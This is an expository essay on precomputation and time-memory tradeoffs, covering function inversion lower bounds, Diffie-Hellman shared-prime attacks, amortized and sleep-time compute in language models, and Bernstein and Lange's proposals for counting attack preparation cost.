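Function inversion also helps with problems unrelated to secrecy. In 3SUM-indexing, someone receives a list of n whole numbers in advance and may prepare S bits of data. A target y then arrives, and the task is to find two numbers on the list that add up to y. Storing the sorted list takes about n entries, and each query then takes about n steps. Storing all the pairwise sums makes each query almost immediate but takes about n² entries.

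In 2017 Goldstein, Kopelowitz, Lewenstein and Porat conjectured that any method with a query time of at most n^c, for a fixed c below 1, would need about n² of memory. Two teams refuted this in 2019. In *Data Structures Meet Cryptography*, Golovnev, Guo and colleagues (2019) treated the problem as inverting the function f(i, j) = aᵢ + aⱼ, where aᵢ is the i-th number on the list. This function has N = n² inputs, so Fiat and Naor's method gives S³T = n⁶. For example, memory of n^1.9 is enough for a query time of n^0.3.

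The only property of addition that method uses is that it is easy to compute. In December 2025 Dinur and Golovnev showed how to exploit the structure of the sums. They split the function into about n smaller ones, each with about n inputs, and applied the newer trick of regenerating a sample from a seed to each. Their method achieves ST = n^2.5, which improves on the earlier rule when S is between n^1.5 and n^1.75. For a list of a million numbers and ten billion stored entries, it takes about 100,000 steps per query, compared with a million for the best previous method. They know of no earlier case of improving Fiat and Naor's method by using the structure of a particular problem.

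Their offline phase takes about n² steps. They noted that reducing this by a fixed power of n would refute the 3SUM conjecture, a well-known claim that no algorithm can take much less than n² time to find three numbers on a list that sum to zero. Less than a year later, Anthropic found such an algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) then gave a simpler one in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. Its core calculation runs through a series of levels. The algorithm completes the lower levels in advance and the upper ones separately for each query, and a single parameter sets the level at which it switches.

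Two widely used conjectures about this problem have failed since 2019, one about how much running time memory could save and the other about how much work the preparation required. Anyone who sets a cap by assuming that the best known method is the best possible takes a similar risk.

### What has been proved impossible

In 1990 Andrew Yao proved a limit on trading memory for running time in a puzzle about closed boxes. Each of N boxes contains a 0 or a 1. A player looks into all of them and writes down up to m bits of notes. Someone then asks what is in a particular box, and the player may open any boxes except that one. A good strategy is to divide the boxes into m groups and note whether each group contains an odd or even number of 1s. To answer, the player opens the other boxes in the group and uses the note to work out the missing bit. With a million boxes and a thousand bits of notes,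 this means opening 999 boxes. Yao's proof shows that no strategy can do better.

Yao proved that function inversion requires ST to be at least about N. According to *Data Structures Lower Bounds and Popular Conjectures* (Dvořák, Koucký and colleagues, 2021), the original proof covered only running times up to about √N, and Anindya De, Luca Trevisan and Madhur Tulsiani later extended the bound to all running times.

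The later proof uses compression. Suppose a method inverts every permutation with S stored bits and T evaluations. Then a permutation f can be described briefly, starting with the S bits. For some y, the description lists the values of f that the online phase looks up, at most T of them. The online phase then finds the x with f(x) = y, so the description can omit that value. Repeating this for other values of y saves about one entry for every T recorded, or N/T entries in all. But most permutations have no description much shorter than a full list of their values, by the same kind of counting that limits short advice strings. S must therefore be at least about N/T to offset the saving.

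Hellman's method for permutations matches this limit, which settles that case. For other functions there is a gap:

| What the method inverts | Rule | S and T if equal, for N = 2³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Any permutation | ST = N | 33,000 |
| A random function (Hellman) | S²T = N² | 1 million |
| Any function (Fiat and Naor) | S³T = N³ | 6 million |
| Proven minimum in all three cases | ST ≥ N | 33,000 |

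The gap widens as N grows, and for a cipher with 128-bit keys such as AES-128 it runs from 2⁶⁴ to about 2⁸⁶. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul were the first to match Yao's bound for general functions, but only for very short running times, up to about log N/log log N. Ignoring constant factors, that is about six steps for N = 2³⁰, and it reduces the memory to roughly a sixth of a full table.

Researchers have proved stronger limits for restricted kinds of method. Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir showed that S²T = N² is the best possible rule for a class that includes both Hellman's tables and rainbow tables, so any large improvement would need a method outside that class. Chawin, Haitner and Mazor (2021) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Time/Memory Tradeoff of Function Inversion* that S + T must be at least about N when the advice is linear, meaning that the advice for the sum of two functions is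 the sum of their separate advice strings. This rules out any substantial saving. The odd-or-even notes in Yao's puzzle are also linear, but they are optimal there, so the same kind of precomputation can be ideal for one task and nearly useless for a similar one.

### Why nobody can close the gap from below

Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan gave one reason for the lack of progress by proving that stronger lower bounds for function inversion would solve circuit problems that have been open since the 1970s. One is to find an explicit function from n bits to n bits that no circuit can compute with size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n. Nearly all functions are too hard for such circuits, but nobody has proved this for an explicit one.

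The connection comes from a theorem of Leslie Valiant. Suppose circuits of this kind could compute every explicit function. Then for each of those functions, one could choose about n/log log n intermediate bits such that, given those bits, each output would depend on at most n^ε of the inputs, where ε can be as small as one likes.

Now let the input be the complete table of f and the output be the table of its inverse. An offline algorithm could compute Valiant's intermediate bits and store them as advice. To invert f at y, the online algorithm would read the advice and the few entries of f that this part of the output depends on. So if small, shallow circuits could compute the inverse table, f could be inverted with somewhat less memory than a full table and very few evaluations. A proof that no such method exists would also prove that some explicit function is too hard for these circuits.

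The method in this argument is very restricted, because y alone determines which values of f it reads. Algorithms like this, which choose all their evaluations in advance, are called non-adaptive. Hellman's walks are adaptive, since each step applies f to the result of the one before. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan showed that ruling out even non-adaptive methods with S and T slightly above √N would improve the best known results in Valiant's model, although non-adaptive inversion looks much harder and one would expect its limits to be easier to prove. A proof that no algorithm can beat Hellman's method would also improve those results, since it would cover non-adaptive algorithms.

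This evidence shows that a proof would be difficult but does not rule one out, and work on circuits has recently advanced. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that OpenAI broke a four-decade-old barrier for depth-three circuits by finding an explicit function that needs 2^s gates, where s grows faster than √n. Solving Valiant's problem this way would require s to grow faster than n/log log n. *Sumset Structure in Local Computation* (2026) still lists logarithmic-depth circuits among the field's "unconquered frontiers".

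The standard tools for proving limits on stored data also stop working at about the same point. *Systematic Data Structure Lower Bounds via the Query-with-Sketch Model* (2026) presents a general technique for data structures that consult both the original data and a short summary of it, but the technique can't prove any limit stronger than roughly ST ≥ N. The paper identifies one earlier result that went further, on multiplying matrices and vectors, but that proof relies on the algebra of matrices and on an enormous number of possible queries.

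Dinur, Keller and Marmor (2025) made more progress on non-adaptive algorithms by studying a different problem. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* deals mainly with discrete logarithms, on which the Diffie-Hellman key exchange in the next section depends. In the example with remainders after division by 17, the discrete logarithm of 11 is 7, because multiplying 1 by 3 seven times gives 11. The best adaptive algorithms that work in every group of N elements follow the rule ST² = N, so S and T can both be N^(1/3). The paper proves that a non-adaptive algorithm needs about √N steps unless its advice is longer than about √N bits. For N near 2³⁰, an adaptive algorithm with about a thousand stored entries needs about a thousand steps, while a non-adaptive one needs about 33,000.

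Here, stored data helps an algorithm much more if it can work in sequence, which gives some support to limits on depth. But the proof doesn't carry over to function inversion, where the gap between known non-adaptive methods and proven limits is wider still. Yao's bound is essentially the only general limit there. *Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* gave the first non-adaptive method that beats the two extremes, though only slightly.

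Nobody can yet prove tight limits on what a given amount of memory makes possible. Suppose a rule allows T = 2¹⁰ steps for inverting functions with N = 2³⁰. By Yao's bound, a system with far fewer than 2²⁰ stored bits will fail on most of them. Hellman's method succeeds on most random functions with about 2²⁵ stored entries. For amounts of memory in between, no one has found a method or proved that none exists.

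Even the guarantee below 2²⁰ applies only to a function the system must treat as a black box. Suppose the function multiplies by 3 and takes the remainder after division by 17. Multiplying by 6 and taking the remainder again undoes it, so a system that has stored this fact can invert the function at any point in a single step, without marks or chains. Given the output 11, it computes 6 × 11 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 15, the original input.

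## Spreading one large computation over many uses

Preparing Hellman's tables takes about as much work as one full search, so they don't help someone who wants to invert a function only once. By the second inversion, using the tables takes less total work than repeating the full search. For N = 2³⁰, a thousand inversions average about two million evaluations each, including preparation, while a full search might take a billion.

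Computer scientists call this average the amortized cost. If the preparation costs P, each use then costs T, and there are q uses in all, the amortized cost of one use is

P/q + T.

Suppose preparation takes P units of computation, and each of q uses then takes T units instead of U. A runtime cap limits only T. Preparing saves computation overall once q is greater than P/(U − T). The table of game moves breaks even only after about a million queries, because filling each of its million entries takes as much computation as one ordinary search.

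### One prime, many connections

Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a widely used method in internet security, turned out to be vulnerable to this kind of sharing. It lets two computers agree on a secret number over a line that others can read. Both use a public prime p and a public number g. One computer picks a secret a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p, and the other picks a secret b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder after division by p, so both get the remainder of gᵃᵇ. With p = 17, g = 3 and the secrets 7 and 4, they send 11 and 13, and both get 4.

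An eavesdropper sees 17, 3, 11 and 13. The best known attack is to find the discrete logarithm of 11, which is the secret 7. This is easier for someone who already has the logarithms of some small primes, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. For p = 17, suppose the eavesdropper has stored that 2 has logarithm 14, 3 has logarithm 1 and 5 has logarithm 5. 11 is not a product of these primes, but multiplying it by 3 gives 33, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 17, and 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. The logarithm of 16 is 4 × 14 = 56, which is equivalent to 8 because the powers of 3 repeat every 16 steps. Subtracting 1, the logarithm of 3, gives 7.

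The stored logarithms depend on p and g but not on the target. The fastest known method for large primes, the number field sieve, has the same division. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, an updated version of a 2015 paper, describe four stages, and the target enters only in the last:

1. Choose polynomials that suit p.
2. Search a huge range of numbers for those that split entirely into small primes. Each one gives an equation between logarithms.
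3. Solve the equations together, which produces a database of logarithms.
4. When a target arrives, express its logarithm in terms of those in the database.

For a 512-bit prime, the first three stages took 7,600, 21,400 and 60,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). The team spread this work, about 10 core-years in total, over thousands of cores and finished it in a week. The fourth stage then took about 70 seconds per target. Scott Aaronson's blog post *NSA in P/poly* gives the size of the database as 2.5 gigabytes and compares it to an advice string that "unlocks exponentially many inputs once you have it".

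In slides on the same work, Adrian and colleagues put the last stage at 10 core-minutes for a 512-bit prime, and also gave estimates for 1024 bits, a length that many servers then used. The formula gives these costs per logarithm:

| | 512-bit prime | 1024-bit prime (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputation, P | 10 core-years | 45 million core-years |
| Each logarithm afterwards, T | 10 core-minutes | 30 core-days |
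| Amortized cost, 1,000 uses | 3.7 core-days | 45,000 core-years |
| Amortized cost, 1 million uses | 15 core-minutes | 45 core-years |
| Uses at which P/q equals T | 526,000 | 548 million |

The figure of 526,000 is rough. If every core of the 36-core server were busy for the full 70 seconds, each use would take 42 core-minutes, and the two amounts of computation would be equal after about 125,000 uses. The 1024-bit estimate may well be too high. The same slides gave an estimate of 36,500 core-years for a 768-bit prime, but another team completed that computation in 2016 using about 5,000 core-years, according to *The Number Field Sieve*, a set of lecture slides.

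Which of two cryptosystems takes less computation to break can depend on the number of targets. Breaking a 512-bit key for RSA, another common cryptosystem, takes about 0.83 core-years, and a single Diffie-Hellman logarithm of that size takes about twelve times as much computation. But each RSA key uses its own number, so the work of breaking one key does not help break the next. From the thirteenth target onwards, breaking Diffie-Hellman with a shared prime takes less total computation than breaking RSA.

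An attacker can also choose how to divide the work between the phases. Adrian and colleagues searched for more equations than they needed, partly because a larger database makes the last stage faster. Speed mattered because they had to find the key while the connection was still being set up, and programs give up on a connection that takes too long. This time limit is a crude runtime cap on the attacker. Finding the key in seventy seconds was still too slow for many browsers, but the team could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending warning messages that reset its timer.

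### Why the work could be shared

Finding a suitable prime takes effort, so most software came with one built in or took one from a published standard. Among popular websites that still accepted 512-bit keys, 82% used a single prime supplied with the Apache web server, and another 10% shared a second. A week of precomputation on each of these two primes was enough to attack nearly all of these sites. Adrian and colleagues estimated that precomputation for one 1024-bit prime would let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to 66% of the servers for one common type of private network. They estimated that a machine that could process one such prime a year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and argued that leaked documents from the US National Security Agency were consistent with the agency having done this precomputation.

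If every connection used a fresh prime, q would be 1 and each 512-bit logarithm would take the full 10 core-years. Salting passwords prevents the reuse of precomputation in the same way. Aaronson suggested that software could choose at random from a library of millions of primes. In a comment on the post, Greg Maxwell objected that this increases the attacker's work only in proportion to the number of primes and does nothing to protect a single valuable target. Aaronson agreed that the library would be a stopgap at best. Longer keys increase the work for every target, including the first. By the estimates above, going from 512 to 1024 bits makes the precomputation 4.5 million times larger and each later logarithm about 4,300 times slower.

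The same applies to any attempt to defeat precomputation by varying the questions. Giving a system only unfamiliar questions stops it from reusing old work on them, but a developer who cares enough about one question can still do the full computation P for that question alone.

### A large cost divided by many uses can still be large

Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, call it a fallacy to conclude from the formula that precomputation hardly matters because P/q shrinks towards zero as q grows. They describe an attack on a standard elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which many systems base their keys. After taking 2¹⁷⁰ steps to prepare a table, an attacker could find each key in about 2⁸⁵ steps. An ordinary attack with no preparation takes about 2¹²⁸ steps per key.

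Suppose the attacker has 2⁴⁰ targets, or about a trillion. The online work comes to 2⁴⁰ × 2⁸⁵ = 2¹²⁵ steps, but the preparation takes 2¹⁷⁰, which is 2¹³⁰ for each target. The attack with the table therefore takes four times as many steps per key as the ordinary one. Even with 2⁸⁰ targets, the preparation would take 2⁹⁰ steps for each, more than the 2⁸⁵ steps of online work.

The attacker can also share work much better by attacking the keys together. In *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, Bernstein (2015) explains that attacking 2⁴⁰ keys this way takes only 2²⁰ times as long as attacking one. For the same curve, that is 2¹⁴⁸ steps in total, or 2¹⁰⁸ per key, with no precomputed table. So having many targets does not by itself justify a large offline phase.

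An average can also obscure how much computation an attacker must do before getting any result. For shorter keys of 160 bits, Bernstein estimates that breaking one takes 2⁸⁰ steps and breaking a million together takes 2⁹⁰, or 2⁷⁰ per key. Bernstein also estimates that serious attackers could perform 2⁸⁰ useful operations in a year. At that rate, the whole batch takes about a thousand years, even though the average is less than nine hours per key. If keys are long enough that nobody can do the computation needed to break even one, the lower average makes no difference.

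Ignoring P can also make a harmless attack look dangerous. Bernstein and Lange ask why anyone should worry more about an attack that runs in 2⁶⁰ steps but takes 2³⁰⁰ steps to find than about one that runs in 2⁷⁰ steps and takes no effort to find. The first attack looks like the worse threat if we count only running time, even though finding it is infeasible. A theorem that a short-running system exists is therefore weak evidence that anyone could build it. This objection is much weaker for a trained AI model that already exists, because someone has already done all of the computation in P and every later user needs only T.

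### Amortized inference

Statisticians and cognitive scientists use the same idea for reasoning under uncertainty, under the name amortized inference, which Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman discussed in 2014. Suppose a doctor considers 20 conditions, each of which a patient may or may not have. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Given symptoms x, the probability of a combination z is, by Bayes' rule,

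P(z | x) = P(x | z) P(z) / (the sum of P(x | z′) P(z′) over all combinations z′).

Computing the sum exactly takes about a million terms for every new patient. The amortized approach uses the same probabilities to simulate many patients, then trains a neural network on them to predict the conditions from the symptoms. The network then gives an approximate answer for a new patient in a single pass. It may do badly on symptoms that rarely came up in the simulations, whereas the full sum is correct for every patient the probabilities describe.

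DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies the term to models that answer questions about images and text. The company, which selects training data, describes a short correct answer as the cached result of deliberation done during training. A model that reasons at length repeats that deliberation each time it answers. The company acknowledges in a footnote that this is an analogy, since nobody trained the model to approximate a particular probability distribution.

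The company's 4-billion-parameter model used 0.41 trillion FLOP per correct answer and was 69.1% accurate. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size that writes out long reasoning, used 14.58 trillion and was 70.4% accurate. This 35-fold difference is between two separately developed models. For a closer comparison, the company trained the same kind of model on the original, unselected data. That version used 0.96 trillion FLOP per correct answer and was 14 percentage points less accurate. These FLOP figures cover only inference, so they include T but no share of P.

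DatologyAI also found that the concise model and the reasoning model each solve problems the other misses, and concluded that selecting data does not simply compress reasoning into fewer tokens. The results therefore show that training can let a model answer with much less compute, but they are weaker evidence that the short answers are stored versions of the long ones.

### Computation between queries

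A model can also prepare after training. A coding assistant can read a program before its user asks about it, and a model that answers questions about a report may have had the report for days. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could use this waiting time. They split each prompt into a context c, available early, and a query q, which arrives later. Before q arrives, the model reads c, predicts what someone might ask, works out facts that could help, and writes a new context c′. It then answers q from c′ with a smaller token budget.

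One of their test problems describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four counters from a stack. Alice moves first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The query, which is given later, asks how many starting sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. Before seeing the query, a model could work out from the rules that Bob wins exactly when the size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. It would only have to count the 404 + 405 = 809 such sizes once the query arrived.

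On school-level word problems and competition problems of this kind, models that prepared before the query reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens after it. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems for a similar number of tokens after the query. But OpenAI's o1 model benefited little, and on the word problems, reasoning without preparation did slightly better when models could use many tokens after the query. Lin and colleagues suggest that prepared notes may distract the model with facts it does not need. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the context. On a more realistic task, finding which files in a software project needed changing, it reduced the tokens used after the query by a factor of at most about 1.5.

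Sharing one prepared context among ten questions lowered the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. Lin and colleagues assume that a token written after the query costs ten times as much as one written before it, because fast responses are expensive to provide. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, a prepared one takes 200, and the preparation takes 5,000. With ten questions at these prices, each prepared answer costs as much as 2,500 tokens written before the query, compared with 10,000 for an ordinary answer. Without the price difference, each prepared answer uses 700 tokens, compared with 1,000. With only one question, it uses 5,200 tokens, compared with 1,000, so preparation may lower the bill while increasing the amount of computation.

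A cap on such a system needs a rule for deciding when the input has arrived. If a document comes on Monday and the question on Tuesday, a cap that starts with the question does not count the work the system did on the document overnight. Starting the cap when the document arrives would count that work, but the cap would then also have to cover whatever else the system does with its memory before the question comes.

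Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, moved this preparation inside the model. An ordinary language model caches intermediate results for the text it has processed and consults them when producing each new token. Their model stops after every 256 tokens and "sleeps", making N − 1 extra passes over those tokens to improve the cached results. It produces no text during these passes, and afterwards it continues at one pass per token. The researchers trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to work this way from the start.

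The models were tested on code from software projects begun in 2025, after the training data was collected. An ordinary model needed 2.10 times as much preceding text to predict the code as well as a model with N = 2, and 2.39 times as much to match one with N = 4. After a prompt of 128,000 tokens, generating text took only 2.6% longer with N = 2 and 7.6% longer with N = 4. During sleep, the computer can process a whole window at once, which is much faster than producing the same number of tokens one at a time.

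Most of the extra computation occurs in training and in reading the prompt before the first token of the answer, each of which takes about N times as much computation as it would for an ordinary model. Lee and colleagues gave the models equal amounts of training text rather than equal computation, so an ordinary model with N times the training compute might have closed some of the gap. Still, a cap on written tokens would not count the extra passes, because they produce no text. The model could also make them while waiting for a user or for the result of a web search.

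### When the stored result is a better method

The Diffie-Hellman database takes up gigabytes and works for only one prime. Some large computations instead produce a short result that works for every input, such as a faster algorithm.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method, short enough to fit on half a page, that multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger ones. For n = 1,024, which is 2¹⁰, applying it at ten levels takes 7¹⁰, or 282 million, multiplications instead of 8¹⁰, or 1.07 billion.

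Over the following decades, researchers lowered the exponent from Strassen's 2.81 to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 operations, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For n = 10,000, the exponents alone give:

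- 10¹² operations for the school method
- about 3 × 10⁹ for an exponent of 2.37
- 10⁹ for an exponent of 2.25

These figures leave out constant factors, which can decide whether a method is useful in practice. If the new method took 1,000 × n^2.25 operations, it would not match the school method until n = 10,000.

In the formula, P is the work of discovering the algorithm, and q is the number of times anyone ever uses it. The stored result is a program of fixed length that works for every n, so as n grows, the program takes up less space relative to the problems it solves. A storage limit strict enough to exclude a table would still allow the program.

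A discovery of this kind also changes what an existing cap permits. If we again ignore constants, a cap of 10¹² operations allows the school method to multiply matrices with 10,000 rows and the new method to multiply matrices with about 215,000. The new method works just as well on matrices nobody has seen before, whereas the Diffie-Hellman database is useless for new primes. Because of the lower bound, later discoveries can improve only the constant and other factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. For most useful tasks, no one has proved such a limit.

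## Counting the work that went into making a program

In the 1990s cryptographers began to state the security of particular ciphers in numbers, as the chance that an attacker succeeds within t steps. To do this they had to define how much work an attack takes, and their first definition left out all the work of preparing it.

### Attackers with t steps

*The Security of Cipher Block Chaining* (Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway, 1994) studies a method banks use to detect forged messages. The sender attaches a short tag computed from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. To make the tag, the sender encrypts the first block of the message, combines the result with the second block, encrypts again, and continues this way to the last block.

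They proved that breaking this method is nearly as hard as breaking the cipher inside it. In a later form of the theorem, an attacker sees the tags of q messages, each with m blocks of l bits. The attacker's advantage over guessing exceeds that of the best attack on the cipher with similar resources by at most q²m²/2^(l−1). For a billion messages of 16 kilobytes and a cipher with 128-bit blocks, this extra term is less than one in 100 trillion.

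Cryptographers still have to judge the cipher itself, which they do by conjecture. For AES-128, a widely used cipher, the natural conjecture is that no attack does much better than trying the 2¹²⁸ keys one by one. The conjecture covers every program that exists within the limit, including programs nobody could ever write.

In the 1994 definition, an attacker is a machine that runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries. Such a machine can have a huge built-in table that lists every possible AES key under the result of encrypting a block of zeros with that key. The machine queries the encryption of that block, looks up the result, and finds the key or the few keys that could have produced it. This takes a few hundred steps, so the conjecture fails.

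In the full version of *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000) defined running time as execution time plus the length of the attacker's program. They wrote that this rule "eliminates pathologies caused if one can embed arbitrarily large lookup tables". Under this definition, an attacker whose program contains the table of all AES keys has a running time of more than 2¹²⁸, because the table's length is included. As an alternative, they suggested treating an attacker as a circuit and counting its gates.

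### An attack that takes 2⁸⁶ steps to run and 2¹²⁸ to find

Bernstein and Lange showed that counting the program's length was not enough. Their attack on AES-128 applies Hellman's tables, described earlier, to the function that maps a key k to the encryption of a block of zeros under k. It uses 2⁴³ tables, each with 2⁴³ entries, and each entry is the end of a chain of 2⁴³ steps. Each table covers about 2⁸⁶ keys, or one in every 2⁴², and together the tables cover a large share of all keys.

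The attack's online phase takes about 2⁴³ steps per table, or 2⁸⁶ in all. The tables also have 2⁸⁶ entries in total, so adding the program's length to its running time still gives roughly 2⁸⁶. Trying every key would take about four trillion times as many steps. The 2000 definition therefore rules out a full table but still allows a compressed one.

Bernstein and Lange stress that AES users have nothing to worry about, because filling the tables takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, as many as trying every key. But the conjecture is that no such program exists, so it is still false.

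In another of their examples, the gap between the work of finding an attack and the work of running it is far wider. The attacker encrypts two fixed blocks under the unknown key, feeds the results to a hash function (which scrambles data into a short string), and keeps the first bit. For random data, this bit is 1 almost exactly half the time. But AES has only 2¹²⁸ keys, so the share of keys that give a 1 differs from one half by chance, typically by around 2⁻⁶⁴. The bit therefore distinguishes AES from a random scrambling very slightly better than guessing does.

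Appending a fixed string s to the hash's input changes the size of this accidental bias. At least one of the 2¹⁹² possible 192-bit strings presumably raises it to about 2⁻⁶¹. The best known method for finding such a string tests around 2¹⁸⁹ candidates with 2¹²⁸ hashes each, or about 2³¹⁷ hashes in total, while running the finished attack takes one hash.

### Counting gates, or chip area

Bernstein and Lange tried four changes to the definition, starting with circuit size, which Bellare and colleagues had suggested. A program can fetch an entry from a table in one step, but a circuit needs wires to every entry, so one lookup among 2⁴³ entries takes on the order of 2⁴³ gates. The change barely affects the AES attack, however, because the attack can do its lookups in batches. It computes all 2⁴³ numbers in a chain first, then sorts them together with the table's entries and scans for matches.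 A circuit can do this with not many more than 2⁴³ gates, so the attack's total is still about 2⁸⁶. Bernstein and Lange reject the change, which would also weaken many existing proofs. Those proofs often keep a record of the attacker's earlier queries, which adds very little to a program's running time but much more to a circuit's size.

The second change is to measure the resources a computation uses as the chip's area A multiplied by its running time T. Hardware designers have used this measure for decades. A chip of area 100 that runs for one hour uses the same amount as a chip of area 50 that runs for two.

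A chip that holds one of the AES tables needs an area of about 2⁴³ and runs for about 2⁴³ steps, so its area multiplied by its running time is about 2⁸⁶. For all 2⁴³ tables, the total is about 2¹²⁹, which is no better than trying every key. The tables lose their advantage because a stored entry takes about as much area as a small circuit that tests keys. A chip filled with 2⁴³ of those circuits would test 2⁸⁶ keys in the same time, with no preparation.

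This change would alter even more theorems than counting gates would, because moving data across a large chip takes time. Sorting n numbers has a complexity of about n^1.5 by this measure, and some readers objected that sorting is known to take only about n log n steps. Bernstein and Lange answered with measurements of energy use. The best reported systems sorted 43,700 items per joule in a batch of ten billion, but only 9,700 per joule in a batch of a trillion. The n log n formula predicts that efficiency should fall by a factor of 1.2, and the n^1.5 formula predicts a factor of 10. The measured drop was a factor of 4.5, and they expected newer chips to come closer to 10.

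Multiplying area by time still doesn't count preparation work. It works against the AES tables because they are enormous, but the 192-bit string s takes up almost no area, so the attack that uses it looks as easy as before. Bernstein and Lange acknowledge that precomputation still helps attacks on a single AES key whose success probability is below 2⁻³², and argue that users need not care about such unlikely successes.

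### One attack for many ciphers

A third option is to require uniformity, meaning that one attack must work against many different systems. An attack on RSA, for instance, would have to handle keys of every length. With enough variety, precomputation becomes useless, for the same reason that salting protects passwords.

Bernstein and Lange reject this option because people use AES itself. One could define the security of a family of 2¹²⁸ variants of AES, but cryptographers have little reason to study the variants, so nobody would have good reason to trust them. For RSA with 3,072-bit keys, any reasonable family of similar functions seems vulnerable to the same precomputation as the original. Most theorems would also need rewriting to compare families of ciphers instead of individual ones.

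### Constructivity: who printed the attack?

The fourth change, which Bernstein and Lange call constructivity, counts the preparation directly. If A is an attack, let B be a program that prints A. The obvious measure of how hard A is to find is the cost of running the cheapest B. But there is always a cheap B that contains a copy of A and prints it, so B must also be short. They define the insecurity of a system as

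the highest probability that A breaks the system, over all programs B of limited size and limited cost that print an attack A of limited cost.

This definition has three limits, while the earlier ones had only one, on A. The probability includes any random choices B makes. Otherwise a tiny program that prints random bits would get full credit for the best attack it might happen to print.

In the AES example, a short B can print the 2⁸⁶ entries by following Hellman's instructions, but this takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Storing some of the entries in B would save time but make B longer. As far as Bernstein and Lange know, no B much smaller than A has a realistic chance of printing A in far fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps. An ordinary key-searching chip consists of billions of copies of one small circuit, so a short program can print its design quickly. The definition therefore excludes the tables while still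 admitting the attacks people could build.

The size limit alone would not be enough. Every precomputation in their paper has a short description, so a short B could print any of the attacks if it had unlimited time.

They recommend both constructivity and the product of area and time. To adopt constructivity, cryptographers would have to restate each theorem to include the size of B and the resources it uses. Some proofs would no longer work, including those that fix a program's coin flips at their best values without showing how to find them.

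| Definition of cost | Cheapest known near-certain attack on AES-128 | Bernstein and Lange's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Execution time (1994) | A few hundred steps | Inadequate |
| Time plus program length (2000) | 2⁸⁶ | Inadequate |
| Number of gates | 2⁸⁶ | Reject |
| Chip area × time | 2¹²⁸ | Recommend |
| Uniformity | Not defined for AES alone | Reject |
| Constructivity | 2¹²⁸ | Recommend |

Bernstein and Lange argue that B can be small, because people design real attacks and a person is a rather small computer by the standards of codebreaking. They also raise the objection that many people working together have produced gigabytes of software. They reply that a short program could in principle simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves and designs the attack. This is a weak defence of a definition that also limits B's running time, since such a simulation might take far longer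 than any limit worth setting. They admit that their reply could fail in this way, among others.

Small attacks pose a more practical difficulty. Bernstein and Lange write that constructivity excludes attacks that depend on a well-chosen s, but this is true only if B is too small to contain s. A limit of one megabyte leaves room for 192 bits, so B could include the right string even though nobody could find it.

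They run into the same difficulty with hash functions. A hash function is meant to make it infeasible to find a collision, which is two inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are more inputs than outputs, so a short program that prints one exists too. Constructivity gives a sensible definition of security if the function's output is longer than the maximum length allowed for B. For SHA-512, a standard hash function with 512-bit outputs, they leave the problem open.

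### Reasons for leaving the definition alone

Cryptographers could also keep the 2000 definition and give up the conjectures that turned out to be false, mainly to preserve the existing theorems. Bernstein and Lange reply that the definition would then rank systems wrongly. Their example is elliptic curves built on a number system with 2²¹⁰ elements. Earlier researchers had found a practical shortcut that breaks these curves in 2⁹¹ steps instead of the expected 2¹⁰⁴. Under the definition, the curves have a security of only 2⁷⁰, because an attack at that level exists, though finding it takes 2¹⁴⁰ steps. By that standard, the 2⁹¹ shortcut is irrelevant and moving to a system with 2²¹¹ elements, where the shortcut doesn't apply, adds almost no security, but specialists all agree that the larger system is much safer.

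Ignoring precomputation can lead users to choose less secure keys, although some defend it as cautious because users who underestimate their security will choose longer ones. Users also need their systems to be fast. DSA digital signatures depend on two primes, and lengthening either one slows them down. Suppose a user's speed limit allows primes of 3,072 and 256 bits. If precomputation isn't counted, an attack on the shorter prime appears to take only 2⁸⁵ operations. The user therefore lengthens it to 330 bits and cuts the other to 2,705 bits to keep the same speed, so that attacking either one appears to take 2¹¹⁰ operations. But real attackers must do the precomputation themselves, and against them the new primes are several bits less secure than the old ones.

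Some defend the definition by arguing that attackers can share preparation among many targets, an argument the previous section addressed. Bernstein and Lange's best reply to all of these defences is that people trust AES and RSA because experts have tried for decades to break them, and those experts nearly always count precomputation as part of an attack. Few have looked for attacks that are slow to find and fast to run, so the decades of failure are little evidence that such attacks don't exist.

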